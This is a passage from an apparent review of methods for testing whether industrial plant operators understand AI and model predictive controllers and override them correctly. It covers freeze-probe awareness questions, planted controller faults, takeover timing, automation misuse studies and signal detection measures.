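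### Turning misunderstandings into questions

Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, report interviews with the same 14 operators. Most believed the network adjusted its important inputs by itself to improve the results. A few thought it could act on the process, for example by changing the reagents in the flotation tanks. Zhang and colleagues suggest the operators expected it to work like the automatic control functions they already knew.

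Operators with less knowledge of AI often mistook the sensor weights for causes, and were puzzled that Kappa was an important input for forecasting Kappa. This is unsurprising, since the current value of a slowly changing variable is a good predictor of its next value. Some operators in both groups also misread the bands showing the accuracy of past forecasts as the range in which the process should stay. Even after the facilitators corrected this, operators generally did not use the bands to judge the forecast.

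Each of these mistakes can become a scored question:

- Copper recovery is falling and nobody touches the controls. What will the model do about it? (Nothing, because it only forecasts.)
- The model gives one sensor the highest weight. If you raise that variable by 5%, will recovery change? (The weight alone cannot tell you.)
- The measured value has left the shaded band. Is the process outside its operating limits? (Not necessarily, because the band shows past forecast errors.)

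Every question should include the option "Cannot tell from this information", and it should sometimes be the wrong answer so that it does not stand out. Interviewing a few operators is a good way to find the mistakes they make about the controller. The scored questions then measure how common those mistakes are and whether a new explanation reduces them.

### Fault diagnosis

Diagnosis questions ask operators to find the cause of a problem. The experimenters might show a recording of the plant's readings and the controller's actions, then ask whether anything is wrong, whether the fault lies in the process, an instrument or the controller, and what the operator would check next. They mark each answer separately. Some recordings should contain no fault, or operators will learn to expect one every time.

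*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised test with 70 online participants, of whom 37 received explanations and 33 did not. Participants watched an AI agent gather ingredients and use devices to complete a recipe in a video game. When the agent did something unexpected, they had to identify what in its surroundings had caused the failure. The study measured satisfaction, trust and mental effort separately from accuracy, to distinguish explanations that people liked from those that informed them. The participants were not operators, but the method suits a control room well.

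The accident at the Nanjing gas plant would make a good diagnosis question. Researchers could show operators the recording up to a few minutes before the first alarm, including the false reading, and ask what they think is happening. Questions about the state of the plant at a particular moment during a live scenario instead measure awareness of the plant.

### Drawings and spoken accounts

An operator can also draw a map of which readings influence which of the controller's moves. The experimenters compare it with a reference map, which they have checked by changing each input and running the controller again. Suppose the reference map has 12 links and an operator draws 10, of which 8 are correct. The operator has found 67% of the real links, and 80% of the links drawn are correct. The experimenters need both percentages because an operator who linked every reading to every move would find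 all the real links but also draw false ones.

Spoken accounts show how people reason as well as what they believe. *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces* recorded air traffic control students thinking aloud in a simulator. The researchers matched the comments to a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps between noticing a problem and acting on it, to follow how each student's strategy changed during training. The same method could show whether plant operators used the explanation at all, which was the main question in the Swedish study.

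Drawings and spoken accounts are slow to score and favour people who express themselves well. Many experienced operators know things they can't easily put into words, and talking may change how they work. Two people should score each account without knowing which display the operator used, and the study should report how often the scorers agreed. These methods are most useful for finding out why someone got a prediction wrong.

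### New cases and later tests

An operator who has memorised the explained examples can answer questions about very similar ones, so a transfer test uses cases that the explanations did not cover. An easy test keeps the same operating conditions but changes the numbers, while a harder one uses a start-up or a time when a different limit is active. In the column, an operator may have learned that the controller cuts feed when the pressure drop is high. A case where it cuts feed to protect product purity would test whether the operator has learned the broader rule that the controller acts on whichever limit it predicts will be broken.

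Much older studies of plant displays took the same concern further. They used DURESS, a simulated heat-and-water process. It is a microworld, a small artificial plant that people can learn in hours. The displays followed a theory set out by Vicente and Rasmussen in *Ecological Interface Design*. The theory aims to support deliberate reasoning about unfamiliar problems without forcing people to reason harder than the task requires. *Ecological interface design and operator competencies* (Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente, 1994) describes how such a display represents the system at several levels at once, broadly from the plant's purpose, through the flows of mass and energy, down to individual pumps and valves.

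*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a six-month experiment that compared an ecological interface with a more traditional display based on a pipe and instrument diagram. Participants started the process up, tuned it, shut it down, and dealt with both routine and non-routine faults. A companion paper, *A longitudinal study of the effects of ecological interface design* (Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente, 1998), examined "deep knowledge" rather than performance. Deep knowledge is roughly an understanding of why the process behaves as it does. Someone can run a familiar start-up from memory without that understanding, but an unfamiliar fault is much harder to handle that way.

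An earlier experiment tried recall as a quicker measure. Researchers had already found that chess experts remember positions better than novices do. In *Memory recall in a process control system*, Vicente (1992) had experts and novices watch a thermal-hydraulic system on two different displays to test whether recall could measure both expertise and display quality. Recall is easy to score, but an operator can remember readings without knowing what a controller will do with them.

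The DURESS studies concern displays that explain a plant, so they are only indirect evidence about explanations of an AI controller. Their length is still worth copying, because the effect of an explanation may change over time. On the first afternoon, the explanation is new to operators and slow to read. After several months, they may read it quickly or ignore it. Operators without the explanation may also have learned how the controller behaves by watching it, so an early advantage could disappear.

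A retest a few weeks later can detect some of this. It needs new questions of the same difficulty, and half the operators should take the two sets in the opposite order, in case one set is harder. The experimenters should also record how much each operator worked with the controller between the tests. Suppose that after a month the average score has fallen from 80% to 60% when operators take the test with the display off, but is still 80% with it on. The operators have then forgotten part of what the explanation taught them, but it still works well as a reference.

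### What ratings can and cannot show

Many studies of explanations ask people for their opinions instead of giving them a scored test. For *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues in September 2023 asked five operators from the LEAG power plant in Boxberg, Germany, what they thought. Their system was another decision aid, a neural network that learned the plant's normal behaviour and flagged departures from it. A dashboard showed similar past events, the signals that contributed most to each anomaly, the actual and expected trends, and related alarms.

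The researchers presented the dashboard to a group of operators during a regular training day, then interviewed five of them separately for about 15 minutes each. They ranged from trainees with a few months' experience to people with 40 years at the plant. The five rated each part of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful"). All five found the dashboard very helpful overall, and the chart of contributing signals received the highest ratings.

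The interviews helped improve the design by uncovering problems that a knowledge test would probably have missed. The researchers had doubted that alarms belonged on the dashboard, because the control system already displayed them, but operators explained that finding the relevant ones by hand took time. Operators also pointed out that new field operators could not read the equipment codes, so the researchers added a tool to decode them. Operators also worried about "chronic dissenters", colleagues who might reject every anomaly and so teach the system to hide real ones.

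The ratings cannot show that operators understood the anomalies. Dix and colleagues designed the explanations to help operators decide whether a flagged anomaly was real, but in the interviews they asked operators for opinions and did not score any such decisions. High ratings could have other causes. Operators liked the comparison of actual and expected trends partly because it saves them from looking up a signal's limits by hand, which helps whether or not they understand the network. They may also have been polite to the people who built the dashboard.

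To compare ratings with test scores, Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the network's reasons, then predict the network's output for an altered case. On the income data, a rating increase from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points, so the ratings were of little use for predicting who would answer correctly. An explanation that combined four methods had the second-highest average rating on those data, 5.10, but raised accuracy by only 0.33 points. However, LIME had both the highest rating and the largest gain, and Hase and Bansal stress that they have not ruled out a link between ratings and accuracy.

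*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that ratings may depend on who is asked and how the question is worded, which makes studies hard to reproduce. It recommends also measuring what people do with an explanation. Ratings are still useful alongside a test score. If operators state their confidence after each answer, experimenters can identify those who are confident but wrong. These operators may be more likely to leave a bad controller running than colleagues who know they are unsure.

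The Swedish and German studies both belonged to EXPLAIN, a European research project that ended in May 2025. ITEA, the research programme behind it, summarises the outcome in *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*. The project covered eight industrial uses, published a guidebook, and brought four prototypes close to practical use, including one that supports flotation operators. ITEA lists interviews, surveys and real-world testing as the evaluation methods, but mentions no scored test of what operators knew.

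The LEAG team already had much of the material for a test. It had ten years of plant data, and field operators keep a log book of their repairs. The researchers could have picked ten past anomalies that turned out to be real and ten false alarms, then asked each operator to judge half of the cases with the explanations and half without.

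## Measuring awareness of the plant while the controller runs

Situation awareness is what an operator has noticed about the plant at a particular moment, what they think it means and what they expect to happen next. An operator who knows the controller's rules well may still not have noticed that it closed a valve six minutes ago. Comprehension tests cover how the controller behaves in general, so they can be given in a meeting room. To measure awareness, experimenters run a plant simulator with the controller switched on and question or watch the operator as the scenario unfolds.

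In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and counted 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. They found little evidence on the validity or reliability of most of the tools. Researchers had used about two-thirds of them on healthcare staff, and far fewer on people who run industrial processes. Some critics also doubt that situation awareness is a single thing rather than a label for several mental processes. Experimenters can avoid much of that dispute by reporting which questions operators answered correctly instead of claiming that awareness rose.

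### Freezing the simulator

The best-supported method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley proposed in 1988. It uses freeze probes, questions that operators answer from memory while the simulation is paused and the screens are blank.

The experimenters draw the questions from an analysis of the operator's job, which lists the operator's goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision needs. For the distillation column, one goal is to prevent flooding, and one decision is whether to leave the controller's feed cut in place. To make that decision, the operator needs to know the current pressure drop, whether the transmitter is measuring it correctly, and what it would become without the cut.

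Moens and colleagues collected the published advice on running the test. Operators should have three to five practice runs. The first freeze should come at least three minutes into the scenario, and later ones at random intervals of three to six minutes. Each scenario needs at least two or three freezes, each with about 10 to 15 questions and a limit of two minutes to answer them all. With 15 questions, operators have eight seconds for each, so the questions have to be short.

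That spacing is too short for slow processes. A variable with a 30-minute time constant makes only 10% of its eventual change in three minutes and 18% in six, so the questions at the second freeze would cover nearly the same plant state as those at the first. Longer gaps make more sense, but they lengthen the session.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) counted how often studies using SAGAT found a difference in awareness when they expected one. They did in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used the method as intended. These figures are encouraging but probably overstate how well SAGAT works, because Endsley invented the method and studies that find differences are easier to publish. The count also assumes that the expected differences were real, which is what an experiment on explanations is trying to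 establish.

There is much less evidence on reliability. In one study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of questions ranks people, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Values above 0.7 are usually considered acceptable. Low values are less worrying here than in a personality test, because someone can easily notice a valve and miss a temperature, but they do mean that a few questions cannot reliably rank individual operators.

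Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, used freeze probes in a setting closer to a control room. Their microworld at Idaho National Laboratory simulated an imaginary chemical plant with two product streams and four levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. More automation improved the plant's performance in normal running but led to poorer awareness and performance when faults occurred. An earlier experiment with 101 psychology students had found no difference in awareness between the levels. The researchers suspected that minimal training and a task that needed constant adjustment had limited everyone's awareness. A pilot run would show whether scores are bunched near the bottom, where an explanation's effect would be hard to detect.

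### Six questions about the column

Suppose the upstream analyser detects lighter feed at 10:00 and the controller makes the needless cut described earlier, from 60% to 56%, because the pressure-drop transmitter reads 3 mbar too high. Two other gauges, at the top and bottom of the column, are accurate, and the difference between their readings gives the true pressure drop. The experimenters freeze the simulator at 10:06, when the transmitter shows 38 mbar and the true value is 35.

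Operator A has no explanation, while Operator B has a display showing the active limit, the controller's planned valve positions and its pressure-drop forecast. The numbers in brackets are marks.

| Level | Question | Right answer | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | What does the pressure-drop transmitter show, to within 1 mbar? | 38 mbar | 38 (1) | 37 (1) |
| Perceiving | Since the analyser detected lighter feed, has the controller opened the feed valve, closed it partly or left it alone? | Closed it partly | Closed it partly (1) | Closed it partly (1) |
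| Understanding | Which limit is the controller protecting: pressure drop, product purity, steam supply or none? | Pressure drop | Product purity (0) | Pressure drop (1) |
| Understanding | Is the pressure-drop reading that the controller uses too high, too low or about right? | Too high | Too high (1) | About right (0) |
| Anticipating | If nobody intervenes, will the controller open the valve, close it further or hold it over the next ten minutes? | Hold it | Close it further (0) | Hold it (1) |
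| Anticipating | If you put the valve back to 60% now, how high will the true pressure drop go: below 40 mbar, 40 to 43, or above 43? | Below 40 mbar | Below 40 (1) | 40 to 43 (0) |

The answers to the first two questions are in the simulator log. The log stores both the displayed and the true pressure drop, so the wording must make clear which one the operator should give. The third answer comes from the earlier faithfulness check, in which the experimenters raise the limit and rerun the controller. The fourth is the difference between the displayed and true values. To get the last two answers, the experimenters save a copy of the simulation at the freeze and run it forward twice, once unchanged and once with the valve at 60%.

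Both operators score four out of six, with two points for perceiving, one for understanding and one for anticipating. But B correctly answered all three questions about what the controller was doing and neither of the questions about whether it was right. A got only one of those first three right but knew that the reading was wrong and that the valve could safely go back to 60%, so only A had good grounds for an override.

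Keeping the scores for the three levels separate, as the published advice recommends, would not have revealed this difference. The experimenters should decide before the study which questions are relevant to the override and report those separately. They should also allow for guessing, since someone guessing on the five multiple-choice questions would get about 1.6 right on average.

### Questions that tell operators where to look

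The fourth question in the table also gives an operator who had never doubted the transmitter a reason to check it when the screens come back. Moens and colleagues report an old objection to SAGAT from Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who argued that stopping a simulation to ask questions can change what people recall and consider relevant.

In Endsley's evidence on interruptions, none of the 11 studies that looked for harm to performance or workload from SAGAT found any. In a test with a planted fault, though, the risk is that the questions help the operator. If B compares the gauges after the freeze and then overrides the controller, the questions have partly caused the override, but the experimenters may credit it to the explanation.

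The cleanest solution is to measure awareness and overrides in separate scenarios, or to end the scenario at the freeze. If the scenario has to continue, adding questions about healthy instruments will make the faulty one less conspicuous. Some operators can also face the same fault without a freeze. If they intervene later or less often than the others, the questions were prompting the others to intervene.

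A related problem is that operators learn over repeated freezes what the experimenters ask about and start watching for it. Drawing each set of questions from a larger pool makes the questions harder to predict.

### Questions without a pause

Experimenters can also question operators while the plant keeps running and the screens stay on. In the usual version, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), a prompt signals that a question is waiting. The operator accepts it when they have time, and the experimenters record whether the answer is right and how long it took. In a control room, a researcher could play a field operator who phones to ask whether the pressure drop is still rising. Researchers should check the answer against the log for the moment the operator gave it, because the plant may have changed after the question was asked.

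An operator may answer quickly and correctly from memory or by knowing which screen to check, and knowing where to look is also useful for supervising a plant. But if B's display names the active limit, B can read it out while A has to work it out, so the difference in their response times would show little more than that the display was legible.

The evidence favours freezing over SPAM. Studies using SPAM found the expected difference 64% of the time, and SPAM harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of the 15 studies that measured these effects. Operators can postpone a SPAM question, so they may answer only in quiet moments, leaving the periods that matter most unmeasured. Operators reading an explanation might also postpone more questions than those without one, so the two groups would answer at different points in the upset.

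### The Process Overview Measure

Neither method was designed for process plants, where operators often care more about a trend than an exact value. Researchers working with nuclear simulators therefore developed the Process Overview Measure from observational studies of how operators monitor plants. Its questions cover the past, present and future behaviour of plant parameters. An operator might be asked, about the past, whether the level in a tank has increased, decreased or stayed the same. Those options make no sense for the present, because a parameter can only change over a period of time.

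Its developers point out that people remember the past by events better than by the clock. "Since the analyser detected lighter feed" is therefore a better way to begin a question than "in the last six minutes".

Scoring needs human judgement to decide which of the thousands of small fluctuations in a simulator log count as an increase. Process experts study plots of the logged data and mark the correct answers. A change counts only if it is visible on the operators' displays and on a plot of suitable scale, is large compared with the variation in normal runs, and represents the main trend. For questions about the past and future, it must also fit within about three minutes.

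Questions about the future are the hardest to mark, because the operator may change what happens after answering. The developers describe running the scenario without an operator to get the answers, but this works only for questions asked at the end, when nobody can affect what happens next. Running a saved copy of the simulation forward from each freeze also works for earlier questions, as long as they begin with "if nobody intervenes". Experts may still need to judge very slow changes.

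The developers tested the measure in two experiments on full-scope simulators, with very different ways of operating the plant. It detected differences between conditions that agreed with their other results, and the experts' markings were adequately consistent with one another. There is less evidence for this measure than for SAGAT, but it comes from the right kind of workplace. The measure's questions are about the process, so an experiment on explanations also needs questions about the controller, such as the third and fifth in the table.

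### Feeling informed and being informed

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to rate their own experience after the scenario. In its full version they give ten ratings from 1 to 7, which fall into three groups: how demanding the situation was (D), how much attention they had available for it (S), and how well they understood it (U). The score is

SART = U − (D − S)

The SART score does not use simulator logs. If an explanation makes a scenario feel easier, so that D falls from 15 to 11 while the other ratings stay the same, the score rises by four points even though the operator reports no better understanding.

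The SART questionnaire is easy to administer and doesn't interrupt the run, but it seems to measure something other than awareness. Most studies that Endsley reviewed found no significant correlation between SART ratings and answers to scored questions. In one study that asked participants factual questions and how confident they were in their answers, people with higher SART scores were more confident but less accurate. The outcome of a run also affects the ratings, because people whose run ended well tend to conclude that they knew what was going on. None of the reviews that Moens and colleagues covered gave evidence of SART's reliability.

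Researchers studying transparency have used several measures of awareness, and their choice can affect whether they find an improvement. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, describes one that used both SAGAT and SART. Participants planned missions for a crewed helicopter working with drones. When the display added the software's reasoning, projected outcomes and uncertainties, SAGAT scores improved but SART ratings did not. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness rather than the awareness itself.

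The opposite disagreement is more dangerous in a plant. Operator B has a clear forecast and a named limit, so B might well feel better informed than A despite being wrong about the transmitter. A SART score would not reveal this, but asking operators how confident they are after each answer, as in a comprehension test, would.

### Eye tracking

Eye tracking involves no questions, so it cannot alert the operator to the fault. A camera records where the operator looks. The experimenters divide the screens into areas and calculate how often and how long the operator looked at each one, and how soon after the fault the operator first looked at a relevant instrument. For the column, the most useful measure would be whether the operator looked at both gauges between 10:00 and 10:06.

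The relationship between eye movements and awareness is uncertain. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, found ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it. In four of them, at least one eye measure correlated significantly with the scores, but this is more likely to happen by chance when a study tests several measures. The correlations involved where and how long people looked, not blinking or pupil size.

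Long looks at a display are also hard to interpret. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people looked at the display for longer when it contained more transparency information, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of extra workload. People could equally have been more interested, or just had more to read. Another experiment found no such difference in looking time.

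Eye tracking works best alongside scored questions. If an operator gets the transmitter question wrong and never looked at the gauges, the display may have drawn attention away from them. If the operator looked at both and still answered "about right", the problem was comparing the numbers, and a display that showed the difference might help. Eye trackers need calibrating for each person, can be uncomfortable with glasses and are sensitive to changes in lighting.

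### Sanneman and Shah's framework for explainable AI

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) proposes using the same three levels both to design explanations and to test them. At the first level, an explanation tells people what the AI system did or is doing. At the second, it tells them why the system did so and how that relates to its goals. At the third, it tells them what the system will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, or what would have to change for a different result.

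This resembles Chen and colleagues' SAT model of transparency, but they began with what a software agent could reveal about itself, whereas Sanneman and Shah begin with what a particular person needs for their task. The experimenters analyse the job, choose explanations that meet its needs, and then give operators "a SAGAT-like test" restricted to the AI system's behaviour. In a control room, a shift supervisor and the operator of one column would need different information, so they would be asked different questions.

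Their third level includes forward simulation and working backwards from a desired result, such as finding the transmitter reading at which the controller would leave the valve at 60%.

They illustrate the test with a planetary rover that searches for water, supervised by an engineer and a scientist. During a freeze, the engineer might have to report the rover's battery level and the power needed to reach the next location, and say whether the battery will last through the journey and the scientific task there. The last question is good because the engineer must combine several facts to answer it. But all three questions are about the battery, and none is about why the rover's learned strategy chose that location. A study of a plant controller would also need questions about the controller's choices.

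The rover is a worked example, not an experiment. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) puts a similar idea into practice, using SAGAT questions at each level to study different explanation techniques. The paper describes the test as highly intrusive because it interrupts the task.

Sanneman and Shah say that awareness supports good performance but does not guarantee it. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance, which is consistent with this view.

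### When the explanation displays the answer

When the explanation and the test are built from the same list of needs, the experimenters ask about information that the designers have already put on the screen, such as the active limit. Operator B earned a mark for "understanding" by remembering two words from the display, but Operator A could have earned it only by reasoning from the plant's behaviour. The same question therefore tested memory in Operator B and inference in Operator A.

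The mark still shows that B read the message and retained it for at least a few minutes, but it doesn't show that B understood the controller better. The experimenters can sort the questions beforehand by whether either display states the answer outright, then report results for the two sets separately. If scores improve only on the questions with stated answers, the operators picked up the information in the explanation.

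The harder questions ask operators to combine the explanation with other information. B's display showed a forecast peak of 42 mbar without the cut. If B had also noticed that the transmitter was reading 3 mbar too high, B could have worked out that the true peak would be 39 mbar, which is inside the limit. No screen showed that figure, and an operator who can work it out has used the explanation to judge the controller.

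## Measuring whether operators intervene at the right time

An operator who has worked out that the pressure-drop transmitter reads 3 mbar too high still has to decide whether and when to take over the feed valve from the controller. An override task tests that decision. Operators supervise a controller that usually runs a simulated plant well but makes mistakes at times the experimenters have chosen, and they can take over from it. The experimenters record whether operators caught each mistake, how long they took, how often they took over when the controller was right, and how well they ran the plant afterwards.

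### Planting the faults

After the Nanjing accident, Yang and colleagues built a trainer that produces three types of fault. These faults would suit an experiment as well as a training course.

| Fault | How to plant it | What an explanation could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets | Give the controller's upper layer a wrong model of the plant | Targets that do not fit together, such as too little air for the oxygen demanded |
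| Uncoordinated moves | Change the limits on how far each valve may move in one step | One flow due to rise well ahead of the others |
| False measurement | Shift a reading that the controller receives | How heavily the move depends on that reading |

To choose its targets, the upper layer uses the equation

y = K·u + d

Here u stands for the inputs, such as the air feed, y for the outputs, such as the argon content of a stream, and d for a correction. K gives the eventual change in each output when an input changes by one unit. Yang and colleagues create the fault by putting wrong numbers into K. In a real plant, K can become wrong if nobody maintains the model. Typically, uncoordinated moves come from poor knowledge of a valve's characteristics, and false measurements come from instruments that drift.

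When the fault is a false measurement, experimenters also have to decide what operators see. If only the controller receives the false reading, operators can catch the fault by comparing the explanation with their own screens. If a transmitter has failed, the controller and the operators get the same false number, and operators need a second instrument to check it. A sudden jump in the reading is also easier to catch than a slow drift, because actual temperatures and compositions rarely jump.

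Normal periods, when the controller is right, matter as much as the faults. The trainer picks at random from ten modes, nine faulty and one normal. If all ten are equally likely, an operator who always takes over is right nine times out of ten. That may be acceptable in training, but an experiment needs many more normal periods.

Some of those periods should contain correct moves that look wrong. Ranjan and Kaisare point out in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC)* that MPC's moves can be unintuitive even when they are correct. They cite earlier work in which operators switched MPC off because its move differed from the one they would have made, or because they did not understand it. A good matched pair for the distillation column is the same feed cut, made once with an accurate transmitter and once with one that reads too high. Operators can tell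 the two cases apart only by checking the gauges at the top and bottom of the column.

The controller should also sometimes fail to act. If the transmitter reads 3 mbar too low, it shows 34 mbar when the true value is 37. The controller then forecasts a peak of 39 mbar and leaves the valve at 60%, and the true pressure drop passes the 40 mbar limit after about 18 minutes.

Before the study, the experimenters can save the simulation at the start of each fault and run copies forward from there. They leave one copy alone to see whether the fault does any harm, and in the others they apply a standard correction after two minutes, four minutes and so on. If cutting the feed to 52% keeps the column below 40 mbar only when it is done within nine minutes, operators have nine minutes to act, not 18. Driving researchers call this the time budget. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed how it relates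 to takeover time and takeover quality in automated cars. However, a car usually asks its driver to take over, while a plant operator has to notice a planted fault unprompted.

### A testbed for MPC and its operators

Ranjan and Kaisare, at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, presented a simulator for this kind of study in 2020. *A testbed for studying the interactions between human operators and advanced control* (Ranjan, Das and colleagues, 2023) is a journal paper about it. The simulated plant has two reactors and a separator that recycles material. The reactors turn substance A into the product, B, but at high temperatures B turns into an unwanted by-product, C. The process has nine measurements and nine valves. Ordinary control loops hold the levels and temperatures, while MPC controls the product's composition by setting the targets for the temperature loops.

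The experimenters can disturb the process and make its automation fail. Operators work from screens that resemble a normal control system, plus one that lists MPC's actions in a table. That table would be a realistic baseline for judging a new explanation. The software logs every keystroke, mouse movement and click, and can run with eye trackers and brain-activity sensors.

These logs help separate noticing a fault from acting on it. An operator might open the trend for the pressure drop at three minutes, check the two gauges at four, and take over at seven. The takeover time is seven minutes, but the operator may have suspected a fault since the third minute. A button labelled "something is wrong" would measure suspicion more directly, but it would also remind operators to look for faults.

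Operators should be able to override the controller in the ways their own plant allows. Yang and colleagues' fault screen lets them only keep trusting the controller, which is the default, or take away its authority. This makes scoring easy, but in a plant an operator might hold the feed valve at 60% and leave the rest to MPC. The experimenters can count that as a correct override if it removes the harm when they test it in a copy of the simulation.

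### The air separation training experiment

Yang and colleagues tested their training simulator with two novices, chosen from five because their starting skills were similar. Neither had changed the load on the real plant. The simulator taught one, assigned at random, by demonstrating load changes, sharing control of the valves, giving advice on request, and taking over when the trainee could not continue. The plant's chief operator, who had averaged 97.6 points out of 100 in a skills competition, taught the other.

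Both novices took 27 manual tests, with no help and no planted faults. The operator taught by the simulator did worse on the first eight but pulled ahead from the ninth. Over the last six tests, that operator averaged 91.7 points and the other 85.3.

In the override experiment that followed, the controller made wrong decisions at set times during three load changes, two from 18,000 to 19,000 cubic metres of oxygen an hour and one from 18,000 to 20,000. The operators had to take over quickly and bring the plant to its target. Both took over in all three tasks, but the operator taught by the simulator did so earlier and scored higher. The shortest lag between a wrong decision and a takeover was 114 seconds, nearly four of the controller's 30-second cycles. Yang and colleagues attribute the lags to the plant's slow response.

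They conclude that the operator trained on the simulator learned to recognise the controller's strange behaviour. That is plausible, because this operator had spent many sessions watching the same control software work properly. But the experiment had only one operator per condition, so any difference between the two people could explain the result. The simulator-trained operator was also better at manual control, and may have taken over sooner because of greater confidence rather than a better understanding of the controller. All three tasks contained a fault, so the experiment didn't test whether this operator would also have taken over when the controller was right.

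Yang and colleagues plan to recruit more participants. Their experiment tested training, and neither operator received an explanation of the controller's decisions during the override tasks. It is useful here mainly as an example of how to plant controller faults and time operators' responses.

### How soon a fault becomes visible

After a sudden error, a variable with a first-order response has covered a fraction f of its eventual deviation by time t:

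f = 1 − e^(−t/τ), so t = −τ · ln(1 − f)

With a time constant τ of 10 minutes, the deviation reaches 20% of its final size after about 134 seconds. If operators can't distinguish a smaller deviation from normal fluctuations, even a skilled operator who relies on that reading alone can't detect the fault sooner.

| Time constant | 10% of final deviation | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 13 seconds | 27 seconds | 83 seconds |
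| 10 minutes | 63 seconds | 134 seconds | 6.9 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |

Any delay before the variable starts to respond adds to these times. Larger faults become noticeable sooner. If the smallest noticeable change is 1 mbar, a fault that will eventually cause a 5 mbar deviation becomes noticeable at 20% of its final deviation, and one that will cause 10 mbar becomes noticeable at 10%. Experimenters therefore have to use faults of the same size in every condition.

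An explanation can overcome this limit when the fault is in the controller's plan. A controller that recalculates every 30 seconds could display a wrong target within 30 seconds, more than 90 seconds before the 20% point in the 10-minute example. An operator who sees that the air target is too low for the oxygen target can take over before any symptom appears. The display would not give this earlier warning of a false measurement, because the targets would look consistent with the reading.

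Each takeover time is worth reporting from both the start of the fault and its first visible symptom, which experimenters can define as the moment a reading leaves its range in fault-free runs. An operator who takes over before that moment must have used the explanation, watched the controller's actions closely, or guessed. The number of unnecessary overrides during fault-free periods indicates how often operators guess.

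### The first fault is different from the rest

Operators are less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis once they have seen the automation fail. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automation* with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. A decision aid diagnosed faults and carried out the repair if the student agreed. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail accepted this diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail once at the start of the session (5%). Whether the aid had been right five times or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference.

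*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* reports that a fault in a simulated pasteurisation plant affected operators' trust over several later trials. A session with 20 planted faults therefore measures one response from an unsuspecting operator and 19 from an alert one. The first response matters more in most plants, because controllers seldom fail.

One solution is to run two sessions, the first long and reliable with a single fault near the end, and the second with many faults and fault-free periods. Reichenbach and colleagues told every student to expect five blocks of work, regardless of the real number, so nobody knew when the end was coming. Experimenters should also vary which fault comes first, so that they can separate the effect of being first from the effect of that particular fault.

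Experience with one type of failure may not prepare people for another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey exposed some of their 24 participants to missed alarms during training. These participants later overlooked fewer faults that the alarm had missed, but were just as likely as the others to accept a wrong diagnosis. Averaging over all types of failure would hide this difference.

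### Why operators miss a fault

An operator can miss a fault without being careless, so every planted fault should be solvable from the information on the screens. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used the same life-support simulation with 56 engineering students. Forty-two worked with one of three decision aids, which gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 accepted the wrong diagnosis, although the experimenters had warned them to check. The other 14 students had no aid, and 13 of them diagnosed the same fault correctly, which shows that the screens gave enough information to solve it.

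The simulation hid each reading until the student clicked on it, so the log recorded which readings each student had checked. Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error.

Reichenbach and colleagues went further by stopping the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, then asking what the student had seen. This let them sort the 11 mistakes in their experiment by cause. Six students had not checked everything. Of the five who had, four seemed to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in, and one knew the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway.

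Experimenters can ask the same questions after an operator misses a controller fault. An explanation that names the doubtful transmitter might help an operator who never looked at the gauges. An operator who saw the contradiction but trusted the controller anyway needs something else, perhaps a record of how often the controller has been wrong in similar conditions.

### Sensitivity and response bias

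Signal detection theory separates better judgement from a greater readiness to override. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* for using it to study how well people catch AI errors. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applies it in two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted.

The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate H is the share of faults that operators caught, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound periods in which they overrode the controller. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard formulas for this kind of analysis:

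d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

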